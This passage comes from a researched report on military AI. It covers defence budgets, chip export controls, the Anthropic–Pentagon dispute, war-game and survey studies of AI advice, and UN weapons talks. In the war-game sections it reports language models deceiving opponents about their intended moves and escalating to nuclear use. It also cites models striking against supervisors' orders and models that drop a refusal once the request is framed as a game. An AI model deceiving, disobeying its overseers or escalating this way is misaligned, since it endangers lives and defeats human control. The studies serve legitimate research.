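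India and Pakistan attacked each other with large numbers of drones for the first time in May 2025. Soon afterwards, an Indian industry group told Reuters that India might spend up to $470 million on drones over the next one to two years, about three times the rate before the fighting. India's dedicated budget for military AI has been much smaller, at about 1 billion rupees ($12 million) a year. This looks like the early stages of a drone race in which AI has so far played a small part.

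Elsewhere the three tests give weaker results:

- Israel set up a directorate for AI and autonomy in its defence ministry in January 2025. Its enemies shape its purchases, but Hamas and Hezbollah cannot match its software, so the build-up is largely one-sided.
- Turkey's biggest drone maker, Baykar, earned about 90% of its 2024 revenue from exports. Profit explains much of its growth without any race.
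- France gives its military AI agency about €300 million a year, and in 2025 Britain promised more than £1 billion for a network linking sensors to weapons by 2027. Both name Russia as a threat, but they are responding to its invasion of Ukraine and the lessons of that war more than to any particular Russian AI system.

### Civilian investment and mismatched budgets

Many claims about an AI arms race rest on figures for civilian investment. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* put private AI investment in 2024 at $109.1 billion in the United States and $9.3 billion in China, a ratio of almost twelve to one. Most of this money pays for chatbots, advertising and office software, so the gap is a misleading guide to military competition. The CSET estimate suggested that the two armed forces spent similar amounts on AI in 2020.

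Civilian spending still matters to armies because they can buy what it produces. Chatham House's *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment* (2026) suggests that a fall in the AI market could turn investors towards cheaper and open-source models, which would let smaller countries compete by applying AI instead of building the most advanced systems. Military use would then spread even as investment fell. It therefore makes sense to count what armed forces pay for, and to discuss separately what they could adopt from industry.

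Even the military figures are treacherous. Three American totals for 2027 lie within $1 billion of each other and cover different things:

- $53.6 billion is the reconciliation request for "Drone Dominance", including defences against drones.
- $54.0 billion is for all autonomous and remotely operated systems, without those defences but with drones from the regular budget.
- $54.6 billion is for DAWG, which combines the first figure with $1 billion of regular money.

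The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) shows that little of the $53.6 billion is plainly for AI. It assigns only $4.5 billion to "collaborative autonomy", in which machines work together. The rest goes to uncrewed systems ($16.9 billion), defences ($14.4 billion), logistics ($13.5 billion), and people and training. The department's *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026), a set of slides for the press, gives a single figure of more than $74 billion for drones and defences.

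Reports give different figures for the AI Arsenal. The budget book lists $46.0 billion, while *Pentagon Seeks Nearly $30B for AI Supercomputing Modernization* (Edwards, 2026) gives $29.5 billion. Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request to build U.S. Military's own AI infrastructure* describes a single purchasing line of $4.2 billion. The smaller figures probably cover only some of the accounts involved. The Pentagon has just failed its ninth audit in a row. Comparisons with China are harder still, because wages and prices differ and Beijing does not publish comparable categories.

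### What officials were reacting to

American officials defending the 2027 request talked about Ukraine at least as much as about China. Lieutenant General Steven Whitney, who helped present it, told DefenseScoop that the United States had to learn from Ukraine's use of drones against drones "at cost and scale". By that reasoning, the United States would probably have bought many of these drones even if China had bought none.

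The evidence of a US–China arms race in AI weapons is therefore mixed. Each government names the other and studies its plans. It is unclear whether American spending on autonomy will surge, and China's spending is unknown. There is little evidence of a modern equivalent of Churchill's promise, in which one government ties a particular purchase of AI weapons to the other's, though secrecy could be hiding such decisions. By contrast, the two governments have responded to each other openly in the computer chip trade, sometimes within a day.

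### Chip export controls

A state can also compete by slowing its rival down. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them, citing their use in military planning and weapons design. The rule covered chips that had both a processing score of at least 4,800 and a connection speed to other chips of at least 600 gigabytes per second. The processing score is the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers the chip works on.

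Nvidia's A100 chip scored 312 × 16 = 4,992 and had a connection speed of exactly 600, so the rule blocked it. Nvidia then offered Chinese customers the A800, which calculated just as fast but had a connection speed of 400. A year later the department dropped the connection test and blocked the A800 too. On 2 December 2024 it tightened the controls again, and the next day China banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which manufacturers use in chips and military equipment. China suspended that ban in November 2025.

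The US government has not always acted as if it were in an all-out race. In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25% of the revenue. The H200 has a processing performance score of about 15,800, more than three times the limit set by US export controls in 2022. Supporters argued that sales would keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology, while opponents said that they would strengthen China's military.

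The controls matter more for training large language models or running many weapons simulations, which take thousands of powerful chips, than for guiding drones. The computers that guide Russian and Ukrainian drones are far below the limits, and some cost about $100. Reuters found Chinese military researchers still referring to restricted Nvidia chips in patents, but could not tell whether the researchers had obtained the chips before the ban. It also found an increase in tenders asking for Chinese-made hardware, which suggests that the controls gave China's military another reason to build up its own suppliers.

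### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Private companies now make the most capable AI models, so governments that want to move faster need their cooperation. In 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

In his January 2026 strategy, Hegseth ordered officials to write "any lawful use" into AI contracts. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and argued that current models were not reliable enough for such weapons. The Pentagon replied that the law already set the limits, and that a supplier should not be able to add its own. Emil Michael told CBS News that the military also had to be prepared for what China was doing.

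In late February Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that the company was a supply-chain risk. The government usually reserves that label for suppliers that a foreign adversary might use for sabotage or spying. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. It said the deal also ruled out mass domestic surveillance and kept people responsible for the use of force, although it accepted the "lawful use" standard. The military therefore still had access to AI despite Anthropic's refusal, and the dispute pushed OpenAI to explain publicly what limits it had accepted.

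Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts because the government had issued them under two different laws. In August a federal court in California ruled that one was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk.

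That argument has some merit, since no commander wants a supplier to be able to change a weapon's software during a war. But almost any company that updates its software has the same ability, and the government did not apply the designation to Anthropic's competitors. The Pentagon could have addressed the technical risk by running a fixed copy of the model on its own computers, or by ending the contract. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (The Next Web, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, 2026). In mid-November, the September ruling and the designation still stood.

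## War games and simulated crises

Researchers and armed forces use simulated crises to study how people and software would behave in a confrontation between major powers. They cannot experiment on a real crisis, and budgets and contracts show only what armed forces want to buy.

In a war game, players make decisions for the sides in an imaginary conflict, and an umpire or a set of rules determines what happens next. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, distinguish games used to train people from games used to answer a question. Games are especially important in nuclear strategy because no two states have fought a nuclear war, so there is no record to study.

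A war game can reveal a way for a plan to fail, but it is a poor guide to how often the plan would fail. If three games out of four end in war, that does not make the chance of war 75%, because the designers began with a crisis in which war was already close. Players also know that nobody will die. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) notes that games push players towards action in a way that real crises do not, and that most designers run too few games to distinguish a pattern from the habits of the people taking part.

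### Games with human players

In 2020 the research institute RAND published *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong, Yurchak and colleagues), which includes a game about forces with AI and autonomous systems. Players chose how much freedom to give their machines and used these settings to signal resolve. The speed of the machines then led to inadvertent escalation, in which one side raised the level of conflict without intending to.

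A software setting is a risky way to send a signal because an opponent cannot see it from outside, as with the Altius drone, and may learn of it only when the machine fires. RAND concluded that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding signals, particularly signals that the other side wants to de-escalate. It also found that crewed systems may deter better than uncrewed ones, perhaps because attacking them would kill people. RAND called its work exploratory, and one game can show only that this kind of escalation is possible. Later that year, Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues (2020), in *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence*, adapted a commercial tabletop game to compare remotely operated and autonomous combat vehicles, but they studied how the vehicles would perform in small battles.

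Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) ran a larger game for *Human vs. Machine*, with 48 teams made up of 214 players with backgrounds in government, the armed forces, intelligence and academia. Each team advised the US president during a fictional crisis in 2026, in which a US carrier group meets a crowd of small Chinese militia vessels near the Taiwan Strait. The teams first recommended rules for using a new AI weapon. In the second move, they were told that the president had used the weapon, regardless of their advice, and that it had misfired and caused casualties among the militia.

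The researchers randomly varied what they told the teams about the weapon's accuracy, the crew's training and China's reaction. Only China's reaction had a detectable effect on what the teams recommended, although accuracy and training should also matter a great deal when deciding whether to let a machine fire. With about 24 teams in each condition, a moderate effect could have gone undetected.

### Experts and language models in the same crisis

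Lamparth and colleagues then gave the same crisis to three OpenAI models. Each model wrote a discussion among six imaginary advisers and chose from the same 21 actions. The table shows how many of those actions each model chose about as often as the human teams did. It also shows how often a team that was conciliatory in the first move became aggressive in the second.

| | Actions chosen about as often as by humans | Aggressive after a conciliatory first move |
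|---|---|---|
| Human teams | – | 65% |
| GPT-3.5 | 16 of 21 | 85% |
| GPT-4 | 10 of 21 | 73% |
| GPT-4o | 9 of 21 | 86% |

GPT-3.5, the oldest model, matched people on the most actions, but it was also more likely than the newer models to fire at Chinese vessels. Counting matches gives that action the same weight as "conduct domestic intelligence", so the model with the most matches is not necessarily the safest adviser. GPT-3.5 also fired more often when the briefing included the president's priorities. The first was to protect American lives and the last was to avoid escalating the crisis, and the model may have given more weight to the first.

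The simulated discussions were much less like the human ones. The imaginary advisers made short statements and hardly ever disagreed, which the researchers call a "farcical harmony". A staff that used such a model to rehearse a debate among advisers would therefore see very little disagreement. Describing every adviser as a strict pacifist or as an aggressive sociopath made no significant difference to the team's choices.

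This study gave mixed results on whether models are more aggressive than experts, though later writers sometimes cite it as proof that they are. All three models were more inclined than people to hold fire unless fired upon. Writing longer discussions made GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 more aggressive, which brought them closer to the human level.

### Eight simulated nations

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes war games with no human players. Eight copies of one model each ran a fictional nation for 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from trade talks to nuclear attack. Another model described the consequences. The team tested five models, running ten games per model in each of three starting situations.

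They sorted the actions into six levels and gave level *x* a score of 2ˣ − 4, so a peaceful gesture scores −2, a display of force 4, a violent attack 28 and a nuclear attack 60. All five models escalated at the start, even when no nation had yet attacked another, and none showed a significant decline in escalation over the 14 days. Military strength also rose, which the researchers describe as arms-race dynamics.

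GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never used nuclear weapons. In the neutral starting situation, nuclear attacks made up 0.21% of GPT-3.5's actions, or about 1.2 of the hundreds of actions the eight nations took in each game. A version of GPT-4 without the usual training to follow instructions and avoid harm averaged about 20 nuclear attacks per game. The explanation it generated for one of them was "We have it! Let's use it." The gap between the two versions of GPT-4 suggests that this training greatly reduces nuclear attacks.

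The scores can mislead because fifteen displays of force count as much as one nuclear attack, so a nation that stays peaceful can score higher than one that starts a war. In the neutral situation, GPT-4 averaged 9.8 points with no violent acts, while Llama-2-Chat averaged 4.4 points with about six violent attacks per game and an occasional nuclear one. Rivera and colleagues also tried two other scales and published the counts of each kind of action, which are easier to interpret than the scores.

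### Payne's 21 nuclear crises

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) tested newer models in a longer contest. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intended action and then chose its actual one. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options that ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne gave each option a number between −95 and 1,000, hid these numbers from the models, and counted an announcement as honest if the chosen action was within 50 points of the announced one.

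| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins against other models | 8 of 12 | 6 of 12 | 4 of 12 |
| Action matched announcement | 72% | 75% | 50% |
| Action well above announcement | 18% | 10% | 24% |
| Reached level 450 (limited nuclear use) or higher | 86% | 64% | 79% |
| Reached all-out nuclear war | 0% | 14% | 7% |

At low escalation levels, Claude's announcements were reliable 84% of the time. When it chose an action between 200 and 500, a range that includes nuclear threats, it went beyond its announcement 70% of the time. Payne calls this deliberate deception, but a false announcement could not mislead the opponent about the move being made, because under the turn rules in the paper's appendix, neither side saw the other's announcement until both had acted. It could still shape a model's reputation.

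At least one side reached level 450 in 20 of the 21 games (95%). Headline writers treated this as the rate of nuclear use, which is nearly right. The number of games with an actual strike may be slightly lower, because two of the options above 450 are threats to destroy cities, and Payne mentions three occasions when a state made such a threat before anyone had used a nuclear weapon. Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out nuclear war, and it did so once. GPT-5.2 reached that level twice because of the game's random accidents, which raised a nuclear move by one to three steps.

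The opponent backed down on the turn after a nuclear strike in only 4 of 28 cases. No model chose any of the eight available concessions, even when losing badly.

GPT-5.2 changed most when a game had a deadline. Without one, it lost all four games against other models and reached level 450 in only one of six appearances. With a deadline, it won six of eight games and reached that level every time. The change in its win rate could be luck, since randomly shuffling those 12 results would produce a split at least as uneven about 6% of the time. The change in its use of nuclear options is much harder to attribute to chance, but the deadline may not have caused it, because the games with deadlines also had different stories. In one, players read that "success requires decisive nuclear action", and in another that defeat would mean the end of their government. Payne acknowledges that the design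 cannot fully separate the effects of the deadline and the story.

The rules also rewarded escalation. The side that chose the more escalatory option gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two choices, and a large enough lead won the game. A model that offered a concession would normally lose territory, so never making one was partly a reasonable response to the rules. Payne's best answer to this objection is that the three models behaved very differently under the same rules and kept their styles when they swapped sides. This shows that the choice of model matters, but it does not show that any of them would escalate as much in a game that rewarded compromise.

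### Newer models and single decisions

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight American and Chinese models on individual decisions instead of whole games. The team wrote 151 scenarios, placed different real countries in them and asked every question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the scenarios about escalation, Baidu's ERNIE chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use least often, in 8% of its answers, and GLM, another Chinese model, did so most often, in 23%. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose actual nuclear use most often, at 1.9%, but was also the most likely to choose no escalation at all.

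Payne's 95% is a share of games and this 1.9% is a share of decisions, so the two results are closer than they look. The two sides in Payne's games made an average of 31 decisions per game between them. If each decision carried an independent 1.9% chance of a nuclear strike, about 45% of such games would include at least one. A small chance per decision can become a serious risk if a government consults a model many times during a crisis.

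The models were also inconsistent: all five answers to the same question agreed in only 43% of the escalation cases. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea, and three did so more often after the researchers added sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible nuclear strike. All eight models are older than the leading ones of December 2026. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes a 2025 test of 12 models by Xu and colleagues, in which better reasoning did not remove the danger and some models launched nuclear strikes against their supervisors' orders.

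### How much the game produces the result

League and Dawson, who work at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, expected their own AI players to escalate. In two versions of a border crisis, the models set their own goals and described their moves freely, and they resolved the crisis without war. When the researchers told one side to settle the dispute on its own terms, the models used nuclear weapons. League and Dawson ran only a few games of each version, so they treat this as a hypothesis. They propose running a few hundred games with one model, varying whether it has a set goal and whether it picks its moves from a menu.

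Instructions can also reduce escalation. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) reran part of Rivera's game with a small model from the French company Mistral. Asking it to think about de-escalation before each move cut the average escalation score by 57%, and making its output less random cut it by 48%. They conclude that calls to keep language models out of national security work are premature. But if fewer than 50 words can halve escalation, a careless or hostile user could presumably raise it just as easily. The experiment also did not measure whether the calmer nations achieved their aims.

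Fictional stakes are a problem for any war game, and they can affect whether a language model answers at all. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), several models refused to answer when the researchers asked directly about launching a strike, yet all nine took part once the same decision became a move in an academic game. Their behaviour in a game may therefore be a poor guide to what they would do if an official asked for real advice. Rivera and colleagues tried to reduce this problem by telling the models that their actions would have real consequences, though nobody can be sure how the models treated that claim. The 2026 study, which *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* cites, also found that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English.

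Researchers have not agreed on why models escalate. Panda and Reddie suspect the cause is the training data, since strategists have written far more about threats and resolve than about accepting defeat or ending a war. Jacquelyn Schneider of Stanford University, who worked on both the Rivera and the Lamparth studies, made a similar point to Politico, according to The Decoder. "The AI is always playing Curtis LeMay," she said, referring to an American general known for his aggressive views on nuclear weapons.

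Armed forces mostly want models to advise people, whereas the models in these games acted alone. A sensible officer would reject a model's proposal to bomb a capital. But Rivera and colleagues argue that busy officials may come to approve a model's suggestions with little thought, and Rautenbach warns of automation bias and complacency in *Play to prevent*. The Minab strike makes that worry credible, but the games did not test it. Wilcox and Metcalf (2026) report in *AI Command and Staff* that the US Army has used generative AI in planning exercises for several years, and that its effect on human judgement remains unexplored. Researchers could test this effect by rerunning Lamparth's simulated crisis with a model advising the human teams, and planting some reckless suggestions in its advice.

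### A war that nobody ordered

CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes the fear of a "flash war", in which automated forces react to each other faster than people can intervene. Simple weapons software could cause one without any language model. This could happen if countries A and B were both patrolling a disputed strait with armed drones and crewed ships, and both had switched their defences to automatic to show resolve.

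| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | A steering fault sends one of B's drones towards A's ship |
| 4 seconds | The ship's gun classifies the approach as an attack and shoots the drone down |
| 6 seconds | B's network detects gunfire and allows nearby drones to fire back |
| 20 seconds | Two of those drones hit the ship's radar |
| 25 seconds | A's network labels every B drone within 5 kilometres hostile, and other ships open fire |
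| 90 seconds | Officers on both sides receive reports that the enemy is attacking |

Each rule is defensible on its own, and each side could show from its records that it was responding to an attack. As in Richardson's equations, the outcome depends on how strongly each side responds. If every reply is 50% larger than the attack it answers, the tenth reply is about 58 times as large as the original attack. If every reply is 20% smaller, the attacks shrink to about a tenth of their original size over the same ten replies.

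Financial markets have already had a collapse of this kind. On 6 May 2010 American share prices plunged within minutes, and the Dow Jones index was at one point down almost 1,000 points. According to the US market regulators' report, an investment fund had started a program to sell $4.1 billion of futures contracts at a pace that depended on trading volume. High-speed trading programs bought some of the contracts and quickly resold them to one another. This raised the volume, so the fund's program sold faster. An automatic five-second pause at the futures exchange stopped the fall there, and most prices soon recovered.

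Comparing war to automated trading exaggerates the speed of war. Trading programs can exchange thousands of contracts in seconds, but a drone flying at 100 kilometres per hour needs three minutes to cover 5 kilometres, and it carries a limited supply of weapons. Those minutes give officers a chance to intervene, though missiles and cyberattacks would leave them less time.

A flash war would be worse than a flash crash in other ways. The exchange could pause trading for everyone, and the authorities later cancelled more than 20,000 of the strangest trades. Nobody has the authority to pause a battle between two navies, and deaths cannot be reversed. Falling prices also attract buyers, which slows a crash, whereas losses in battle may persuade a commander to use the remaining weapons before the enemy destroys them. The same pressure creates the danger of a first strike with nuclear forces.

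People could still stop the exchange in the strait if B admitted that its drone had malfunctioned and A believed it. Payne's games give some reason for doubt. Accidents happened in 86% of them, and only the side that had one knew it was unintended. That side could have said so publicly, but in several games Claude reasoned that its opponent's uncertainty would provide cover for a deliberate nuclear threat.

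Armed forces can also design their systems to limit the scale of their responses. For example, a ship could defend itself automatically against whatever is attacking it, but need an officer's approval to fire at anything else. In the imaginary strait, that rule would not save the first drone, but it would stop A's other ships from opening fire at 25 seconds. A navy can adopt the rule without a treaty, but it would react more slowly if the attack turned out to be real.

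## Surveys and survey experiments with soldiers, the public and experts

War games take hours of each player's time, so few people can take part, but a survey can put a narrower question to thousands. An opinion poll asks everyone the same questions and counts the answers. In a survey experiment, researchers randomly vary what people read and compare the groups' answers to see whether the change affected them. According to Brookings' *Trust but verify*, earlier studies of Australian and Korean soldiers were more descriptive than experimental, so they cannot show what causes soldiers to trust AI.

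### Public and expert opinion

In late 2020 the polling company Ipsos asked people in 28 countries how they felt about the use in war of weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention. Across those countries, 61% opposed it. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that wants a ban, commissioned the poll. In the question, Ipsos told respondents that the United Nations was reviewing the weapons' strategic, legal and moral implications, but gave no reason why an army might want them.

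Public support for autonomous weapons depends partly on what people are told about them. In experiments Horowitz published in 2016, Americans became more willing to develop autonomous weapons when they read that other countries or groups were developing them, and more willing to use them when the weapons would protect American troops. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, cites this work but calls the evidence on competition ambiguous for drones, because a separate study found that competition did not affect public support for trade in them. Lushenko also cites research by Rosendorf and colleagues in which Americans' approval of autonomous weapons fell most when the weapons were prone to misidentifying targets. The 61% is therefore a first reaction to a short description, and a government could probably reduce it by publicising a rival's weapons.

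In a 2019 survey of 524 AI researchers who had published at leading machine-learning conferences, Baobao Zhang and colleagues also found overwhelming opposition to researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons, but much less opposition to work on military logistics. This survey and the Ipsos poll predate the mass use of guided drones in Ukraine, so opinions may have changed.

### How people use a machine's advice

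In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) gave people a task, because asking them whether they trust AI does not show how they will use it. They surveyed 1,000 adults in each of nine countries: the United States, Britain, France, Sweden, Russia, China, Japan, South Korea and Australia. The Russian and Chinese samples included only city dwellers.

Each person judged whether ten aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy, using the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. They had 7 or 10 seconds per aircraft. In most rounds an adviser then suggested an answer, and the person could change theirs. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was a human analyst or an algorithm, whether it had finished "extensive testing and training", and whether its answer was right.

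They also measured each person's background in AI, combining knowledge, familiarity and experience. The table gives the estimated chance that someone changed their answer after advice from the algorithm.

| | Lowest level | Peak | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of AI | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Familiarity with AI | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Experience with AI | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| All three combined | 20% | 25% | 16% |

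Horowitz and Kahn explain the curve as a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate what they understand. People who know nothing about AI are wary of it, those who know a little rely on it too readily, and those who know more recognise its limits. In the raw data, reliance peaked among people whose background in AI was about average.

However, a changed answer is not necessarily a sign of automation bias. The advice was right about half the time, so some people who changed their answers were correcting a mistake. Many also had little reason to prefer their own judgement, since participants averaged 2.65 correct answers in five practice rounds, when guessing would have given 2.5. Among people who did badly in practice, about half of the changes that affected accuracy were improvements for those with the least AI background, compared with nearly 70% for those with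 the most. This suggests that knowledge of AI helps people tell good advice from bad, though people who know more about AI may also differ in other ways.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who had attended university and were no older than 25. In the easier rounds, where people could check the AI's advice against the picture, cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% of trials and civilians in 9.0%. Those shares are low partly because the totals include trials in which the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, a cadet had an estimated 8.3% chance of following it, compared with 18.2% for a civilian, after adjustment for practice scores, AI background, age and sex.

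Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, and conclude that people are more likely to ignore good advice than to follow bad advice. That conclusion is doubtful because the comparison seems to include trials in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds each and a four-in-nine chance of AI advice, about 524 trials should have included AI advice, and the comparison contains 516. If so, a cadet who was right, saw the AI agree and kept the same answer would count as having rejected correct advice.

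The result on wrong advice is stronger, but Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that the study cannot establish that military training caused the difference. Cadets got 77% of the practice rounds right and civilians got 52%. A difference remained after adjusting for those scores, but the civilians came from nine countries and took the survey in 2022, before ChatGPT made AI familiar, while the cadets took it in 2025. Fewer than half of the invited cadets completed the survey.

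Cadets changed their answers almost twice as often when the adviser was labelled as having finished extensive testing, although advisers with and without the label were equally likely to be right. Kahn and colleagues treat this as well-judged trust, which it would be if the label were accurate. But the result also suggests that a supplier's assurances could sway officers who are otherwise careful.

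People may defer more to real systems than to this one. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people made more automation-bias errors when software was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. An officer who has seen a system make good recommendations for months may stop checking them.

### What officers trust and support

In October 2023 Paul Lushenko of the US Army War College ran two experiments with officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges, which train future generals and admirals. *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies* (Lushenko, 2023) describes the first, in which officers read about AI that helped with either battlefield tactics or strategy, under either human or machine oversight. A baseline group read a description without those details.

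Officers were most wary of AI making strategic decisions under machine oversight. Their trust was 18.8% lower than the baseline group's, and their support 18.3% lower. With human oversight of strategic AI, trust was 10.5% lower. Yet support for battlefield AI under machine oversight was about 6.5% higher than the baseline, although officers did not trust it to the same degree. Lushenko attributes this partly to commanders' belief that faster targeting will win wars. Lushenko, Henschke and the philosopher Robert Sparrow discussed these officers and a separate study of cadets in the podcast *AI, Trust, Culture, and the Military (Part 2)*. Lushenko said that military culture had taught senior officers to support technology they did not trust, and that cadets could be trained to trust machine-directed combat. Sparrow warned against simply deferring to younger soldiers, because growing up with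 a technology can make people less critical of it.

The second experiment used a conjoint design, which varies many features at once and estimates the average effect of each. Each officer rated nine random combinations of features for a new AI technology in a large war. The table shows how much each change affected trust on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Change in the scenario | Effect on trust |
|---|---|
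| Civilian deaths rise from 0–2 to the largest number offered | −0.31 |
| Precision rises from the lowest level to the highest | +0.11 |
| The machine acts alone instead of sharing control with a person | −0.09 |
| International rules apply instead of none | +0.09 |
| The army uses it for intelligence instead of strikes | +0.07 |
| Its contribution to the mission rises from medium to high | +0.05 |
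| A rival has it instead of an ally or partner | No clear effect |

Trust fell further when a fully autonomous system carried out strikes, though trust in these systems still averaged 0.59, above the midpoint of the scale. Lushenko presents these results as evidence about strategic decisions, but the officers were judging a technology that army forces used in battle. The study had no outside funding, though Lushenko worked at one of the colleges whose students took part.

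Mentioning a rival raised support among the American public but did not raise officers' trust. These results are compatible because support and trust are different things, and an officer can doubt that a weapon works and still want it because China has one. In the first experiment, officers who thought other countries' adoption compelled the United States to follow did trust AI more. That is only a correlation, and it may arise because people who are already impressed by AI are more likely to worry about falling behind in it.

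### Automated nuclear threats

Strategists have long compared nuclear crises to the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel has an advantage because swerving is no longer possible. A leader who let a computer decide whether to launch nuclear weapons might gain a similar advantage.

Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, tested this idea on 800 members of the British public. Participants read that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and that President Putin had vaguely warned NATO against using missiles or strike aircraft there. They then read one of two explicit threats to answer such an attack with at least one nuclear weapon. In one, Putin would decide whether to launch, and in the other, a computer would launch automatically.

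People who read the automated version put the chance of nuclear use about 12 percentage points higher than people who read the other version, and the chance of an accidental launch about 13 points higher. Twenty percent of them strongly opposed defying the threat, compared with 11% of the other group.

In a second experiment with about 1,060 people, Schwartz and Horowitz removed a sentence saying that the computer, rather than Putin, would make the final decision. The automated threat was still more credible, but its effect on willingness to defy Russia was no longer statistically significant.

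They then showed all the threats to 117 British members of parliament (MPs).

| MPs' average answers | Vague warning | Putin decides | Computer decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of nuclear use if NATO defies Russia | 34.3% | 38.5% | 39.1% |
| Opposition to defying Russia, on a 7-point scale | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| Chance of an accidental launch | – | 26.3% | 28.2% |

Automation did not make the threat significantly more credible to MPs, but they were about 9 percentage points less likely to support defying it when it was automated. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have been less certain about how a computer would behave, or may have thought that backing down would be easier to justify to voters. If the first explanation is right, automation would help an aggressor even if its target did not think a launch was more likely. But the 9-point difference represents only about ten MPs,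 and most of the change in MPs' estimates of how likely nuclear use was came from making the threat explicit.

The scenario also removed a major practical obstacle by having British and American intelligence confirm that the automatic system was on. A real opponent might have no way to check. Even the Soviet "dead hand" left the launch to an official in a bunker if its sensors detected a nuclear explosion and it lost contact with the leadership. The experiment also did not test whether governments would back down in a crisis. Payne found that threats led to counter-escalation more often than to compliance in simulated crises between AI models.

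MPs did not think automation made an accident significantly more likely, perhaps because they assumed a state would test such a system thoroughly. Specialists have been more worried. Schwartz and Horowitz cite a 2021 survey of 85 experts, most of whom thought emerging technologies such as AI increased the risk of unintended nuclear escalation. Their concern has a precedent from 1983, when a Soviet warning system reported an American missile attack and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm.

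### Survey answers and real strikes

People answering a survey are not tired or under attack, and no commander is waiting for their answer. The cadets classified ten aircraft and took about 12 minutes to finish the whole survey, and nobody in these experiments faced a workload close to a thousand targets in a day. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American group that campaigns to reduce nuclear weapons, argues that a person who must approve that many is "rubber-stamping".

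The officers' stated wariness also seems to conflict with the over-reliance on Maven that Bloomberg reported in the Minab case. Officers may be cautious when surveyed about an unfamiliar system, then become less cautious after using one every day. Or their doubts may not stop them from using AI, since Lushenko found that officers support AI they do not fully trust.

Concern for civilians had the largest effect in Lushenko's second experiment, but the scenarios stated the number of deaths as fact. Officers relying on a wrong database entry, as at Minab, do not have such a figure.

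Organisations can also make mistakes that a test of individual judgement would miss. Kahn and colleagues doubt early reports that Israeli officers had only seconds to review Lavender's targets. They cite later reporting by The Washington Post and attribute the problem to the confidence level that commanders chose to accept. If they are right, an officer could check every name as the rules required and still approve many wrong targets.

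The hardest rounds of the aircraft task, in which the researchers completely hid one of the three identifying features, are closer to the situation at Minab because people could not verify the AI's advice. Kahn and colleagues left these rounds out of their main comparison because following advice that nobody can check is not clearly a mistake. Cadets in these rounds could only guess, but an officer with an old picture of a target can ask for a new one. The experiment did not offer that choice, so it cannot show how often officers would ask for a new picture.

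## The diplomatic record: attempts to limit AI weapons

Most governments want binding rules on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention. But several of the states that build the most advanced weapons have so far accepted only general principles and voluntary promises.

### Thirteen years of talks

The CCW, the UN convention on conventional weapons, dates from 1980 and has 128 member states. Its main text is mostly procedural, and the restrictions are in five protocols, on weapons such as mines, incendiary bombs and blinding lasers. Each protocol binds only the states that ratify it. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026) cites a Guardian report that the CCW has produced no new law regulating weapons in 30 years. States last restricted the use of a weapon through the CCW in 1996, when they tightened the rules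 on mines. The protocol they adopted in 2003 deals instead with clearing unexploded munitions after a war.

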